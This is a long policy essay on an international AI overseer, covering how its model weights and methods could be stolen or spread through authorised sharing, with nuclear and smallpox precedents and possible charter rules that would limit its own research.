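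*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that states already try to get at American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by applying for remote jobs under false pretences. It considers ordinary commercial background checks inadequate against this. If an international overseer had promised its members a fair share of posts, they could place people there without deception. The overseer would also struggle to get warnings, since intelligence services would hesitate to describe a rival's methods to an agency that employs the rival's citizens.

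Equipment raises the same difficulty. SL5 allows hardware and software only from the organisation itself or from an extremely reliable source. The United States and China would not agree on such a source, because each would suspect a hidden flaw in chips made by the other.

The security level an overseer could reach therefore depends on who is trying to steal from it. Against criminals and states outside the agreement, a well-funded overseer could probably match the best companies at SL3 and, with help from its members, reach most of SL4. Against its own members, it would be less secure than an SL3 rating suggests. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but only those like a disgruntled employee, who has good access and few resources. A scientist planted by a member state would have an employee's access and the backing of an intelligence service, which is the kind of threat SL4 or SL5 is meant to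 stop.

Weights might still be reasonably safe from such a person, since sealed equipment and split access can keep any one scientist from copying the file. Methods are much harder to protect. At the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff working on the most sensitive techniques would accept limits on travel and perhaps live on site, but scientists on loan from their governments will eventually go home and take what they remember with them. Such an agency probably could not keep a short, important method from any determined member for more than a year or two.

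Mutual suspicion can make theft harder. If the two people in the room come from rival countries, a spy service has to recruit both, and each has a motive to report the other. Fuchs was part of the British team at Los Alamos, and none of his colleagues there had the job of watching the British. But this arrangement only works against theft that a colleague can see, so it doesn't stop someone from memorizing information.

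### When the host country takes the laboratory

Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND adds that an organisation will have a significantly harder time protecting them in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. An international laboratory has to be in some country. Its treaty would normally bar the host's police from entering without permission, but a government that had decided to break the treaty would ignore that clause too.

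Unlike a spy, a host country that seized the laboratory would get the computers along with the model's weights, and could also detain many of the people who know how everything works. It could start using the model the same day, whereas Baruch allowed a year for a country to put a seized atomic plant to use.

Encryption could stop soldiers who seize the laboratory from using its models, provided the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the chips and somebody abroad holds the keys. The chips would have to withstand attackers with physical access and unlimited time, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection in current commercial AI chips does not cover physical attacks. The laboratory could also arrange to destroy the keys in an emergency. Somebody would need the authority to do that within minutes, knowing that a false alarm could leave the members without a model worth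 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The members might prefer to split the laboratory among several countries so that none held a whole model. This is possible for storage but awkward for training, which constantly moves large amounts of data between chips. The SL5 draft keeps each enclosure for weights inside a single building and sends large transfers between buildings on encrypted physical media. The draft says this could make training across several sites infeasible. The model would probably have to be in one place while the laboratory was training or running it, and the host country could take it then.

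An open seizure would warn everyone else, as Lilienthal's consultants said of atomic plants. The host state seems more likely to infiltrate the laboratory quietly. It licenses the telephone network, supplies the electricity, clears imported equipment through customs and issues the visas, and its officials could use any of these to get someone inside. But the laboratory couldn't keep the host at a distance, because it would depend on the host for protection, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did in 2018. A great power could protect the laboratory better than a small neutral state could, but the other great powers would be less willing to trust it as host.

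### Whether the overseer adds to what developers already lose

Supporters of an overseer can reply that companies leak too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several cases. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, through access the company had given a contractor. A thief may not need to break in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six firms based in China of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

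On this view, an overseer adds risk only if it holds something the developers do not, or holds many developers' secrets in one place. The argument is fairly strong for a single borrowed model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing a model's weights to a spy service, and that an overseer with a second copy has a 10 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 28 per cent, so the overseer adds eight percentage points. If the developer's own chance were 60 per cent, the overseer would add only four. Security is therefore a weak reason for a careless company to refuse to share its model.

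The reply does not apply to a model or method that only the overseer has. Under a halt, developers cannot lose it because they do not have it, so the overseer's 10 per cent annual chance of losing it is the whole risk for as long as the laboratory keeps it.

Storing several developers' secrets in one place can make it more likely that a thief gets all of them. Suppose five developers each have a 20 per cent chance of losing their secrets in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a spy service gets all five sets by robbing the developers separately is about 1 in 3,000. If all five have given their secrets to an overseer with a 10 per cent chance of a break-in, the chance is about 1 in 10. The first figure is certainly too low, because a service that can rob one company can often rob the next, but the gap would still be large. The secrets may also be worth more together,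 because a technique from one company can often improve a model trained with another's.

Testers already attract thieves for this reason. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) describes two incidents that year at METR, a non-profit that tests models from several leading developers. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 of free credit over three weeks. METR's own use was so heavy that nobody noticed at first. In May, attackers probed its systems, trying to reach frontier models. METR found that it had accidentally left a way into unpublished evaluation data, though it saw no evidence that anyone had used it. METR is small and holds far less than an international overseer would, but attackers could still hope to reach several companies' models by breaking into it.

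## How authorised sharing spreads dangerous knowledge

Even if nobody stole its research, an overseer could teach its members how to make dangerous AI, because teaching would be part of its job. It would have to explain its rules to the governments that obey them, train inspectors and give members some benefit in return for their funding. All of these duties move knowledge out of the laboratory with the director's approval.

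Published papers are available to everyone, including states that never signed the treaty. Through technical assistance, the overseer sends experts and equipment to members that ask for them, for example to set up a national testing institute. Fellowships bring members' scientists into the overseer's laboratory for a year or two, where they learn practical skills that papers leave out. Permanent staff take their knowledge home when their contracts end. Members that paid for the research may also claim its results as part-owners.

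Authorised sharing breaks no rules, so it sets off no security alerts. A scientist who learns on a fellowship how to bring out a model's hacking skills can do it again in her own ministry, and the overseer may find out years later or never. Tighter security would not prevent this, because the overseer gave her access.

### What members get for joining

Most governments have no company that could train a frontier model. They would give up little today by joining a treaty that limits such training, but they would also gain little, because a halt that prevents a disaster protects the countries that stayed out too. Members benefit more than outsiders only from what the overseer can reserve for them, such as posts, training, computer time, early sight of results and perhaps the use of its models. Their diplomats will probably bargain hardest over these benefits.

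Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for what the IAEA Bulletin (2005) calls a "system of rewards and benefits". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) delivers some of these benefits through its Technical Cooperation programme. When the agency's board cancelled some Iranian projects and suspended others, countries including Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained that the board was using the programme as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Developing countries also saw a threat to their rights. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation.

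The programme paid even countries that had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, tabulates these payments from 1997 to 2007.

Recipients also outnumber suppliers. The IAEA had 138 member states in 2005, but only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations. Far fewer could train a frontier AI model, so if each member of an overseer had one vote, the states that wanted knowledge would easily outvote those that had it.

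### Canada's reactor in India

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Asia. The reactor was a copy of one at Canada's Chalk River laboratory. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to keep the chain reaction going. Reactors of this kind are good at making plutonium. The United States sold India the heavy water, and the reactor, called CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960.

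India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave Canada no right to inspect it. Indian engineers, who had trained at Chalk River and in American laboratories, made about half of the first load of fuel themselves, so Canada had little control over the fuel either. Separating plutonium from used fuel takes a chemical process, and the nuclear powers had already published the leading one out of enthusiasm for peaceful atomic energy. In 1964, India finished a separation plant beside the reactor at Trombay, with help from an American engineering firm.

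In 1971 the Canadian Prime Minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that using Canadian equipment to make a nuclear explosive would force Canada to reconsider its help. She did not accept his reading of the agreement. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The claim was not absurd, since Oppenheimer had told the UN in 1947 that atomic blasts might one day be useful for excavation, but few foreign governments believed it. Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days and ended it for good in 1976, but CIRUS kept running until 2010.

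India might well have built a nuclear explosive without Canada. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led its programme, had been building it up since the 1940s and could have asked other countries for help. The aid probably saved India years. It consisted of a research reactor, some training places, a published process and a set of engineering drawings, none of which was a weapon until India combined them. Canada's only remedy was to stop sending aid, which India no longer needed.

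### Whether nuclear aid spread nuclear weapons

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann statistically compared peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements between states with later weapons programmes. He found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), he analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little support for the idea that norms and concern about proliferation explain why suppliers help.

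The IAEA's own Technical Cooperation programme is a closer precedent for an AI overseer. Brown and Kaplow examined it in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), and they point out that earlier work had ignored it although it is the most widely available source of nuclear help. They found that countries receiving aid on the fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Much of the agency's aid concerns medicine and farming, so the subject of the help seems to matter.

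The main difficulty with such findings is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for peaceful help, so aid and weapons programmes would tend to occur in the same countries even if the aid made no difference. Rich industrial countries are also more likely to sign agreements and to be able to build weapons.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested the narrower claim that nuclear power programmes lead to weapons programmes. For each year from 1954 to 2000, he checked which countries began pursuing a bomb the following year.

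| Country in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 5,418 |

On the broader definition, countries with nuclear power programmes were two and a half times as likely to start seeking a bomb. But after Miller allowed for industrial capacity and national income, their odds were only 1.4 times as high, which he could not distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24. Among countries that tried for a bomb, four of the nine with power programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

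The percentages correspond to about four weapons programmes in the 780 observations and eleven in the 5,418, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Miller acknowledges the weak statistical power but responds that most of his estimates were small and negative, whereas a strong link should have produced large positive ones.

Miller's results contradict Fuhrmann's less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power station. Miller counted power stations but not research reactors, so he did not count CIRUS, which made the plutonium for India's first explosion, as a power programme. He also says he was not testing whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons, a claim he considered close to a tautology.

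Miller agrees that power programmes make a state technically more able to build a bomb, but he thinks politics usually outweighs this. Foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and sanctions can cut off the fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons, for example if foreign projects absorb the engineers that a bomb programme needs.

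An AI overseer could count on only part of this. Its fellows and technical advisers would give it useful contacts in national laboratories, and it might notice sooner if a laboratory began forbidden work. But a government that has learned a training method will still know it after being cut off from future lessons and new chips. The nuclear findings that point to safety therefore depend on the supplier's power to cut off a recipient, and an AI overseer would have that power mostly over hardware and hardly at all over knowledge.

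### Know-how in jointly owned plants

In 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked experts from 26 countries whether states should own enrichment and reprocessing plants jointly instead of each building their own. In their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the experts listed the spread of sensitive technology to unauthorised parties among the risks of a shared plant, and wrote that this risk depended mainly on how much access the partners had. They wanted transfers of the technology kept to a minimum and strictly controlled.

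Their two main examples differed in whether the partners shared the technology. At URENCO, from which Khan stole his centrifuge designs, the British, Dutch and German partners originally shared it. In EURODIF, the partners shared the cost and received enriched uranium, but the plant stood in France and only France had the technology. The experts thought both had worked. They noted that URENCO later found a way to build a plant in another country without giving that country access to the sensitive technology.

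The group also found a trade-off in multinational staffing. Colleagues from different countries can watch one another, which makes it harder for any one country to divert nuclear material. But the more deeply foreign staff take part, the more of them learn how the plant works. The deepest level on the experts' scale of involvement was joint research, design and construction. An AI overseer that wants staff from rival states to watch one another would have the same problem more acutely, because its main product is knowledge.

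A country that hosts a shared plant without already having the technology also gains know-how, suppliers and a research programme, all of which could hide work on an undeclared plant. The experts suggested that members might promise not to run parallel plants, and that a group of states could agree to leave research on the technology to the joint body. The Baruch Plan had proposed something similar for explosives. Such promises restrain governments, but their scientists keep what they have learned.

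EURODIF's partners had to trust France to deliver enriched uranium. Iran bought a stake in the 1970s, received no enriched uranium from EURODIF after the Iranian revolution, and later cited the experience as a reason to enrich uranium itself. Members that receive only a service will keep asking for the technology if they fear that somebody might cut off the service.

### Sharing AI with member states

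National AI institutes already share some of their work. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024, and the international network of institutes has run a pilot exercise with testing software from Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues warn that closer forms of joint testing may require giving partners privileged access to the models and the testing systems. They suggest that rivals could avoid exposing secrets by testing for problems such as bias and false content. That would suit two governments looking for a safe joint project, but not an international overseer, whose purpose is to test for dangerous capabilities.

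The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI has called for shared AI infrastructure and for giving more countries access to what already exists. Such benefit sharing can take very different forms. The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues considered might distribute powerful models, while MAGIC's members would have shared in its discoveries and income.

Letting members use a model on the overseer's computers would resemble EURODIF, because they would get the model's answers but not the model itself. The overseer could refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but users could still copy some of the model's skill through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Handing over the weights would give members more than URENCO's partners got, since the weights are the finished product. A member worried about being cut off, as Iran was, would have good reason to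 insist on the weights.

Sharing computer time is a middle option. Members could misuse it, but it is one of the easier benefits to control because an overseer can meter its own machines. Sharing money from a successful product, or a medicine discovered with AI, would not spread dangerous methods. Members without an AI industry might accept these benefits instead, but the offer would have to be generous because they would be giving up the chance to build one.

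### What a publication adds when open models are close behind

The harm from publishing a method depends on how soon everyone would have had it anyway. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a company's private model can do something dangerous in January, a model with the same ability could be available for anyone to download by May.

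Publishing a method gives outsiders a head start of roughly *r* + *L* − *i*, where *r* is the time until a leading developer would have found the method itself, *L* is the lag before open models catch up, and *i* is the time outsiders need to put the published method to use. If a developer would have found the method in two months, open models lag by four months, and outsiders need one month to apply it, publication gives them a head start of five months. If developers had already been using the method for three months, *r* is −3 and, with the same *L* and *i*, outsiders gain nothing. An overseer that writes about techniques already common in closed models therefore gives outsiders little advantage.

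The four-month estimate is for models overall, and it is too low for some dangerous skills. Open models may lag further on a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, if their developers left material on it out of the training data. A paper explaining how to add that material back could save outsiders much more than four months.

A short lag between closed and open models also makes it more dangerous to publish elicitation methods. Companies can block a new method in the models they run themselves, but not in open models. With a four-month lag, open models of similar ability to today's best closed models soon exist, so an overseer cannot rely on companies' control of those closed models to keep a published method harmless.

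The reassuring half of the argument does not hold under a halt. Open models would catch up with the level the treaty allowed and stay there, and *r* would last as long as the halt. If the overseer published a method for exceeding the limit in the second year of a ten-year halt, outsiders could have it about eight years early.

### Why equal sharing can help one rival more

A leading state has a different worry, that cooperation will help a rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish cooperation that advances a rival "differentially" in this way from cooperation that advances AI for everybody. The rival might apply the joint results, or learn from the people and resources the project gives it access to.

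Sharing discoveries with all members can narrow or widen the gap between a leader and its rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and a secret method that makes each worth four, while its rival has five units and ordinary methods. The leader's effective compute is 40 and the rival's is 5, an eightfold gap. If the overseer's researchers independently discover the leader's method and share it with all members, the leader gains nothing, the rival rises to 20, and the gap shrinks to twofold. If the overseer instead shares a new method that quadruples effective compute but works only in runs of eight units or more, the leader rises to 160, the rival stays at 5, and the gap grows to 32-fold.

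The overseer usually could not tell in advance which of these it was doing, because developers keep their methods secret. A leading state would expect the first outcome and tell the overseer as little as possible, while a trailing state would suspect the second and might demand compute as well as methods.

Some knowledge helps both sides about equally. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a technique for stopping AI systems from copying or improving themselves without permission might be shared for the same reason, if doing so revealed nothing else of value.

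Sharing can also benefit both sides over time. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and such American ventures strengthened the technology industry of China, a rival of the United States. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models. Developers around the world adopted it, so American AI benefited too. At the time, however, few governments treated AI as a military technology, and nobody was enforcing a limit on AI development.

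Bucknall and colleagues think shared computers are less likely to give a rival an unnoticed advantage, because everyone uses the same system and can more easily see what the others are doing. An overseer's laboratory would have the same protection, but would lose it if a scientist took a method home and ran it on national computers.

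## Limiting what the overseer may research

The overseer's founders could reduce several risks at once by restricting its research, since nobody can steal a method that its researchers never develop, and no member state can ask for a share of it. Few treaties have tried to restrict research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and acquiring biological weapons but does not regulate research. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), its negotiators set research aside because it is much harder to prohibit than manufacturing and they did not want to get stuck on which kinds to allow. An overseer's founders would have an easier task, since they would be writing rules for a single institution whose budget they control.

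### A rule of need

The charter could allow a project only if its results might change a limit, a warning or an inspection. Before starting, the researchers would write down which decision the project could affect, what results are possible and what the overseer would do after each. If the overseer would do the same thing whatever the result, the governing board would refuse the project.

Suppose the limit on training is 10²⁴ FLOP, and researchers want to test whether models at that limit can plan a serious cyberattack. The project is allowed if the board would lower the limit upon learning that they can and keep it upon learning that they can't, but not if the board has already decided to lower it for other reasons. The rule also excludes most work on making models cheaper or more useful, including products that member governments might want.

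Auditors could check compliance by comparing what the researchers wrote beforehand with what the overseer later did. They would need to look at many projects, because if each has a one-in-ten chance of changing a decision, ten in a row will change nothing about a third of the time, even if everyone is honest.

A rule that research must be relevant to the overseer's work would still allow some of the most dangerous projects. For example, whether a new training method makes each computing operation as useful as ten is highly relevant to where the limit on computing should be, but the overseer would have to develop the method to find out. Oppenheimer's division between peaceful and warlike bomb research had the same weakness. The founders could require researchers to use the least dangerous way of getting the answer, which would often mean stopping once they had a yes or no. The relevance rule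 would also block people who explore a model without a particular suspicion, though testers find some faults that way. An exception for models that are already public would add little risk.

### A rule of scale

A ceiling on the compute used in any one training run is much easier to check. The overseer's computers could carry the same meters that it puts in other people's data centres. Inspectors from member states, rather than the overseer itself, could read the meters, and they would not need to understand or even see the research.

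A ceiling on training compute prevents the overseer from training the very large models that a thief would most want. It does little to limit improvements in training methods. If such improvements kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the past rate that Scher and colleagues cite, after five years a model trained at a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that needs about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

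A compute ceiling also does not cover most work on improving finished models. Scher and colleagues propose a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate their proposed agreement, and would require states to report runs above 10²² FLOP. One of their examples of an existing model took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied typically used about 0.1 per cent of the original training compute. For this model, that is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the reporting threshold.

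The founders could instead forbid the overseer to build anything more capable than existing models. This comes closer to what they care about, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the overseer would have to pause its training runs at intervals to test the unfinished model. The charter would also need to specify which tests count, because a model that is mediocre at most things might still be the best in the world at designing pathogens. The permitted level would rise during a race, whenever a company released something better, but would stay the same under a halt. Even then, the overseer would have plenty to study. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.

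### Case-by-case approval and the smallpox committee

Neither rule leaves much room for judgement, so the founders might prefer a committee that reviews each project. The World Health Organization (WHO) has had one since 1999 for research on variola, the virus that causes smallpox.

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Vaccination ended natural transmission in 1977, and a laboratory accident in Britain caused the last human case a year later. By 1983 the only known stocks of the virus were in the United States and the Soviet Union. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, recommended destroying both stocks in 1999.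 That year it postponed the destruction to allow more research, and WHO set up the committee.

WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee that oversees all research with the live virus, safety and security inspections of the two laboratories, sequencing of the virus's genome and distribution of its DNA to other researchers. The committee has members from every WHO region, takes advice from outside scientists and reports to the Assembly each year. A scientific subcommittee reviews research proposals.

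Proposed research must help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, in case smallpox returns. According to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024), a 2007 resolution requires the research to benefit public health for humanity, and the resulting countermeasures must be available to WHO's members. A 2002 resolution called for approved research to aim at definite outcomes, have a time limit and undergo periodic review.

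Other laboratories may work with pieces of the virus's DNA but may not hold more than 20 per cent of the genome. WHO relies on national governments to enforce this limit. In 2015 an expert group urged member states to change their public health laws to give WHO's recommendations on variola DNA legal backing. It also asked WHO to revise the recommendations urgently because synthesising genomes had become cheap.

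The committee's most disputed advice was to let the two laboratories insert a gene that makes the virus glow green, so that they could test drugs more easily. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee made at least six other recommendations, one of which would let laboratories around the world work with fragments as large as a fifth of the genome. Some researchers found at least two of the six controversial, and campaigners urged WHO to reject the advice and destroy the stocks. A committee report (WHO, 2004) referred the questions of genetic engineering and DNA distribution to a biosafety group, and then to a higher committee for a final decision.

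### Whether the smallpox research drifted

Critics can point out that the World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed the date for destroying the smallpox virus stocks. In 2010 a review commissioned by WHO concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. WHO reported that all the live-virus proposals the subcommittee approved for 2013–2014 were requests to extend earlier approvals. In 2019, according to the campaign group PHM, the committee itself saw no need for live virus in developing new vaccines, beyond the studies it had already approved. In 2024 the Assembly nevertheless endorsed keeping the virus, partly to help prevent and respond to mpox, a disease caused by a related virus. It plans to review the question again by 2029.

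Defenders of the research can point to its results. Scientists tested the antiviral drug tecovirimat against live variola before American regulators approved it in 2018, and Russia has since licensed a new smallpox vaccine. When mpox spread to many countries in 2022, health authorities used smallpox countermeasures against it, so including mpox in the research's purpose was hardly a pretext. The committee advised by consensus that the virus should be kept.

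The two sides seem to be applying different tests. The 2010 review considered whether the stocks were essential, whereas the Assembly's 2007 resolution requires only that the research be beneficial. A programme that is not essential can still pass the second test for decades, because better preparation for smallpox will always be of some benefit. Any charter that allowed an AI overseer to do research "for safety" would probably have the same problem. Case-by-case approval therefore works better when the committee may approve only research that is strictly needed.

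The committee's other weakness is that it can refuse only the research that the two laboratories propose to it. In 2014 somebody found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a Maryland laboratory. Three years later a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a close relative of variola, in about six months for $100,000. The team did not need the committee's permission, since horsepox is not smallpox. The WHO committee wrote in its summary that recreating such genomes "did not require exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills, significant funds, or significant time" (quoted in Defense One, 2017). *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) describes the work as crossing an important line in biosecurity and bringing the return of smallpox one step closer.

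Reviewers also can't foresee every result. Australian scientists accidentally made a potentially lethal form of mousepox while looking for a way to control mice, and a committee would probably have approved their plan.

An AI laboratory would also send a committee far more proposals than two virus laboratories do. If 200 researchers each ran ten experiments a week, the committee would have 2,000 decisions to make every week. It would have to approve whole classes of experiments at once and review individually only the few that looked dangerous, which the researchers could identify better than the committee could.

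### A fixed order of powers

The founders could also grant the overseer's research powers one at a time. The overseer might begin by researching verification methods, then test other people's models, then build small models with dangerous traits, and train large models last, if at all. In 1946, planners wanted to release atomic secrets in stages for similar reasons.

The overseer's research would proceed in stages, each opening only after outsiders certified that certain conditions were met. This order would keep the overseer from acquiring dangerous models before it could protect them or knew whether states were obeying the treaty. Before it could hold developers' model weights, for example, professional hackers might have to spend six months trying and failing to steal a dummy file from it. Before it could train a large model, inspectors might have to account for nearly all the world's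 AI chips.

A stage of research is easier to open than to close, because staff and member governments would resist giving up work they had begun, as they would at MAGIC. A more awkward problem is that the overseer needs some knowledge early, since its first task is to set limits and it can hardly set them well before it has tested any models. A sensible order would therefore allow tests on public models from the beginning. A theft from the overseer at that stage would give the thief few new weights, though the overseer's testing methods would still need protection.

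### An end date with renewal

A research mandate could expire after, say, four years unless the members renewed it. This would force them to review work that might otherwise continue out of habit, and anyone could easily check whether the vote took place.

If members can't agree on what to do with the smallpox stocks, the stocks stay in their freezers. An overseer's research mandate could instead lapse unless members renewed it, and the overseer would then have to switch off its training computers and delete the weights of any model it had built. If renewal needed two-thirds of the votes, a programme that had stopped being useful would be fairly easy to end.

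A research programme that expires unless governments vote to renew it would also be easy to end for bad reasons. A government could withhold its vote until it won a concession on another issue, and a state planning to cheat would welcome the loss of the overseer's researchers. The best researchers would start looking for other jobs a year before each vote. Exempting verification research, which inspectors need for as long as the treaty lasts, would reduce this damage. End dates also suit large models and computers, which can be deleted or switched off, better than methods, which researchers will still know after the programme ends.

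### The research provisions of MIRI's draft agreement

The halt that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in 2025 combines several of these rules. It restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required;
- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored sites, or for evading the compute limits;
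- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. A division of the agreement's international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would sort restricted research into prohibited work, which nobody in a member state may do, and controlled work, which governments must monitor. States may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

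The technical body would have considerable freedom. It would lead research on monitoring chips, test any model that developers train within the limits, and watch for new ways of getting more capability from old models. It would also keep a whitelist of approved training techniques, and runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those techniques. It could authorise training above the 10²⁴ limit for purposes that its director-general considered safe, such as safety evaluations.

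The article on restricted research binds states but lists no research that is off limits to the technical body's own staff. The staff would have to work in some member state, which must stop prohibited research by anyone within its jurisdiction, but international bodies usually have legal immunity from their hosts. The main check is political, because the United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Their rivalry might well make this a strong check, but only against research that one of them opposes. If both wanted a larger model, the text would let them authorise one.

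Under the draft agreement, the director-general can immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The agreement itself has no end date, only a review conference every three years. A simple improvement would be to apply the thirty-day limit to the technical body's own exceptions. A large training run usually takes longer than that, so it would then need the Council's approval.

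### Three proposals

Suppose that an overseer is enforcing a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP and its researchers submit three proposals.

The first team wants to tell from a data centre's power use and network traffic whether its chips are training a model or only running one. To collect examples, they would train small models, using 10²¹ FLOP in total.

The second team wants to test an older model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, because its developer now plans to let anyone download the weights. They would train the model further on biology, using 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and measure how much it could help an amateur make a pathogen.

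The third team wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, to forecast what the next generation could do if the halt ended.

| Rule | Chip monitoring | Pathogen test | Forecasting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | allowed: improves inspections | allowed: could stop the release | allowed: could change the limit |
| Scale | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Case by case | quick approval | approval with conditions | depends on the committee |
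| Fixed order | first stage | once security is good enough | last stage, if ever |
| End date | little effect | staff delete the altered model | staff delete the weights but remember the methods |

Every rule allows the chip-monitoring project, and rightly, because a cheat would learn little from it about building better models. The only real worry is that a cheat might use the results to disguise training, so the team should keep some details to itself.

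The compute ceiling would not restrict the pathogen test, which uses very little compute but might produce the most dangerous object of the three. The rule of need is more useful, and it allows the test because the developer has not yet released the weights and the overseer could still stop the release. If the model had been public for a year, nobody could recall the copies, and the case for the test would be much weaker. Health agencies might still want a warning, but the team could probably provide one without the further training. A committee could attach conditions, such as requiring the team to score the model on separate steps and never assemble a complete set of instructions.

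Only the ceiling firmly stops the forecasting run. The run's supporters have a good argument under the rule of need, since a forecast would help the members decide whether to end the halt. A committee ought to ask whether the team could instead train a series of models from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP and project the trend. That would give a good enough forecast if abilities grow smoothly, but smaller runs might miss a sudden jump just above the limit. If the team suspects such a jump, the committee would have to decide how much a better forecast is worth. A committee of AI researchers would probably be more tempted to approve the run than a committee of security officials.

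### The danger of staying behind

An overseer that obeys these rules may fail to notice the danger it is meant to detect. The consultants of 1946 would have objected on these grounds. MIRI's draft is open to the same objection because the models its technical body can examine would mostly be uninformative about secret progress. Above 10²² FLOP, lawful developers use only whitelisted techniques, so their models cannot show what a new technique would do. If a secret laboratory found a new technique, the technical body would probably learn of it from a spy or a whistleblower, and its staff would have little experience to help them judge the report.

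The overseer can partly make up for doing less research by setting its compute limit lower than current knowledge requires. If methods improve threefold each year and the overseer's knowledge lags by six months, it can divide its limit by about 1.7 and be as safe as if it were up to date. With a lag of one year it would divide by 3, and with two years by 9. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 in a single step. Allowing for one more surprise of that size would lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³. People would lose the use of models between the two limits, but that seems reasonable if it avoids having a laboratory that could leak the next advance of that size.

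A lower limit does not protect against a kind of AI that needs very little compute. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded, and they propose restricting that research too. The objection is strongest here, but it supports a small group that reads widely and tries ideas at a small scale. It gives no reason to train a frontier model, which would teach the group mainly about the kind of AI that is already familiar.

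The horsepox case also suggests that working with the most dangerous material is not always the best way to learn about a danger. Two laboratories had live smallpox throughout, but the new threat came from cheap DNA that other people could order. WHO's committee understood what had happened from a summary of the Canadian work, without having to repeat it. An AI overseer could learn the same way if the people doing the work talked to it. Under a halt, however, anyone who made such a discovery in secret would be breaking the law and would have good reason to keep quiet.

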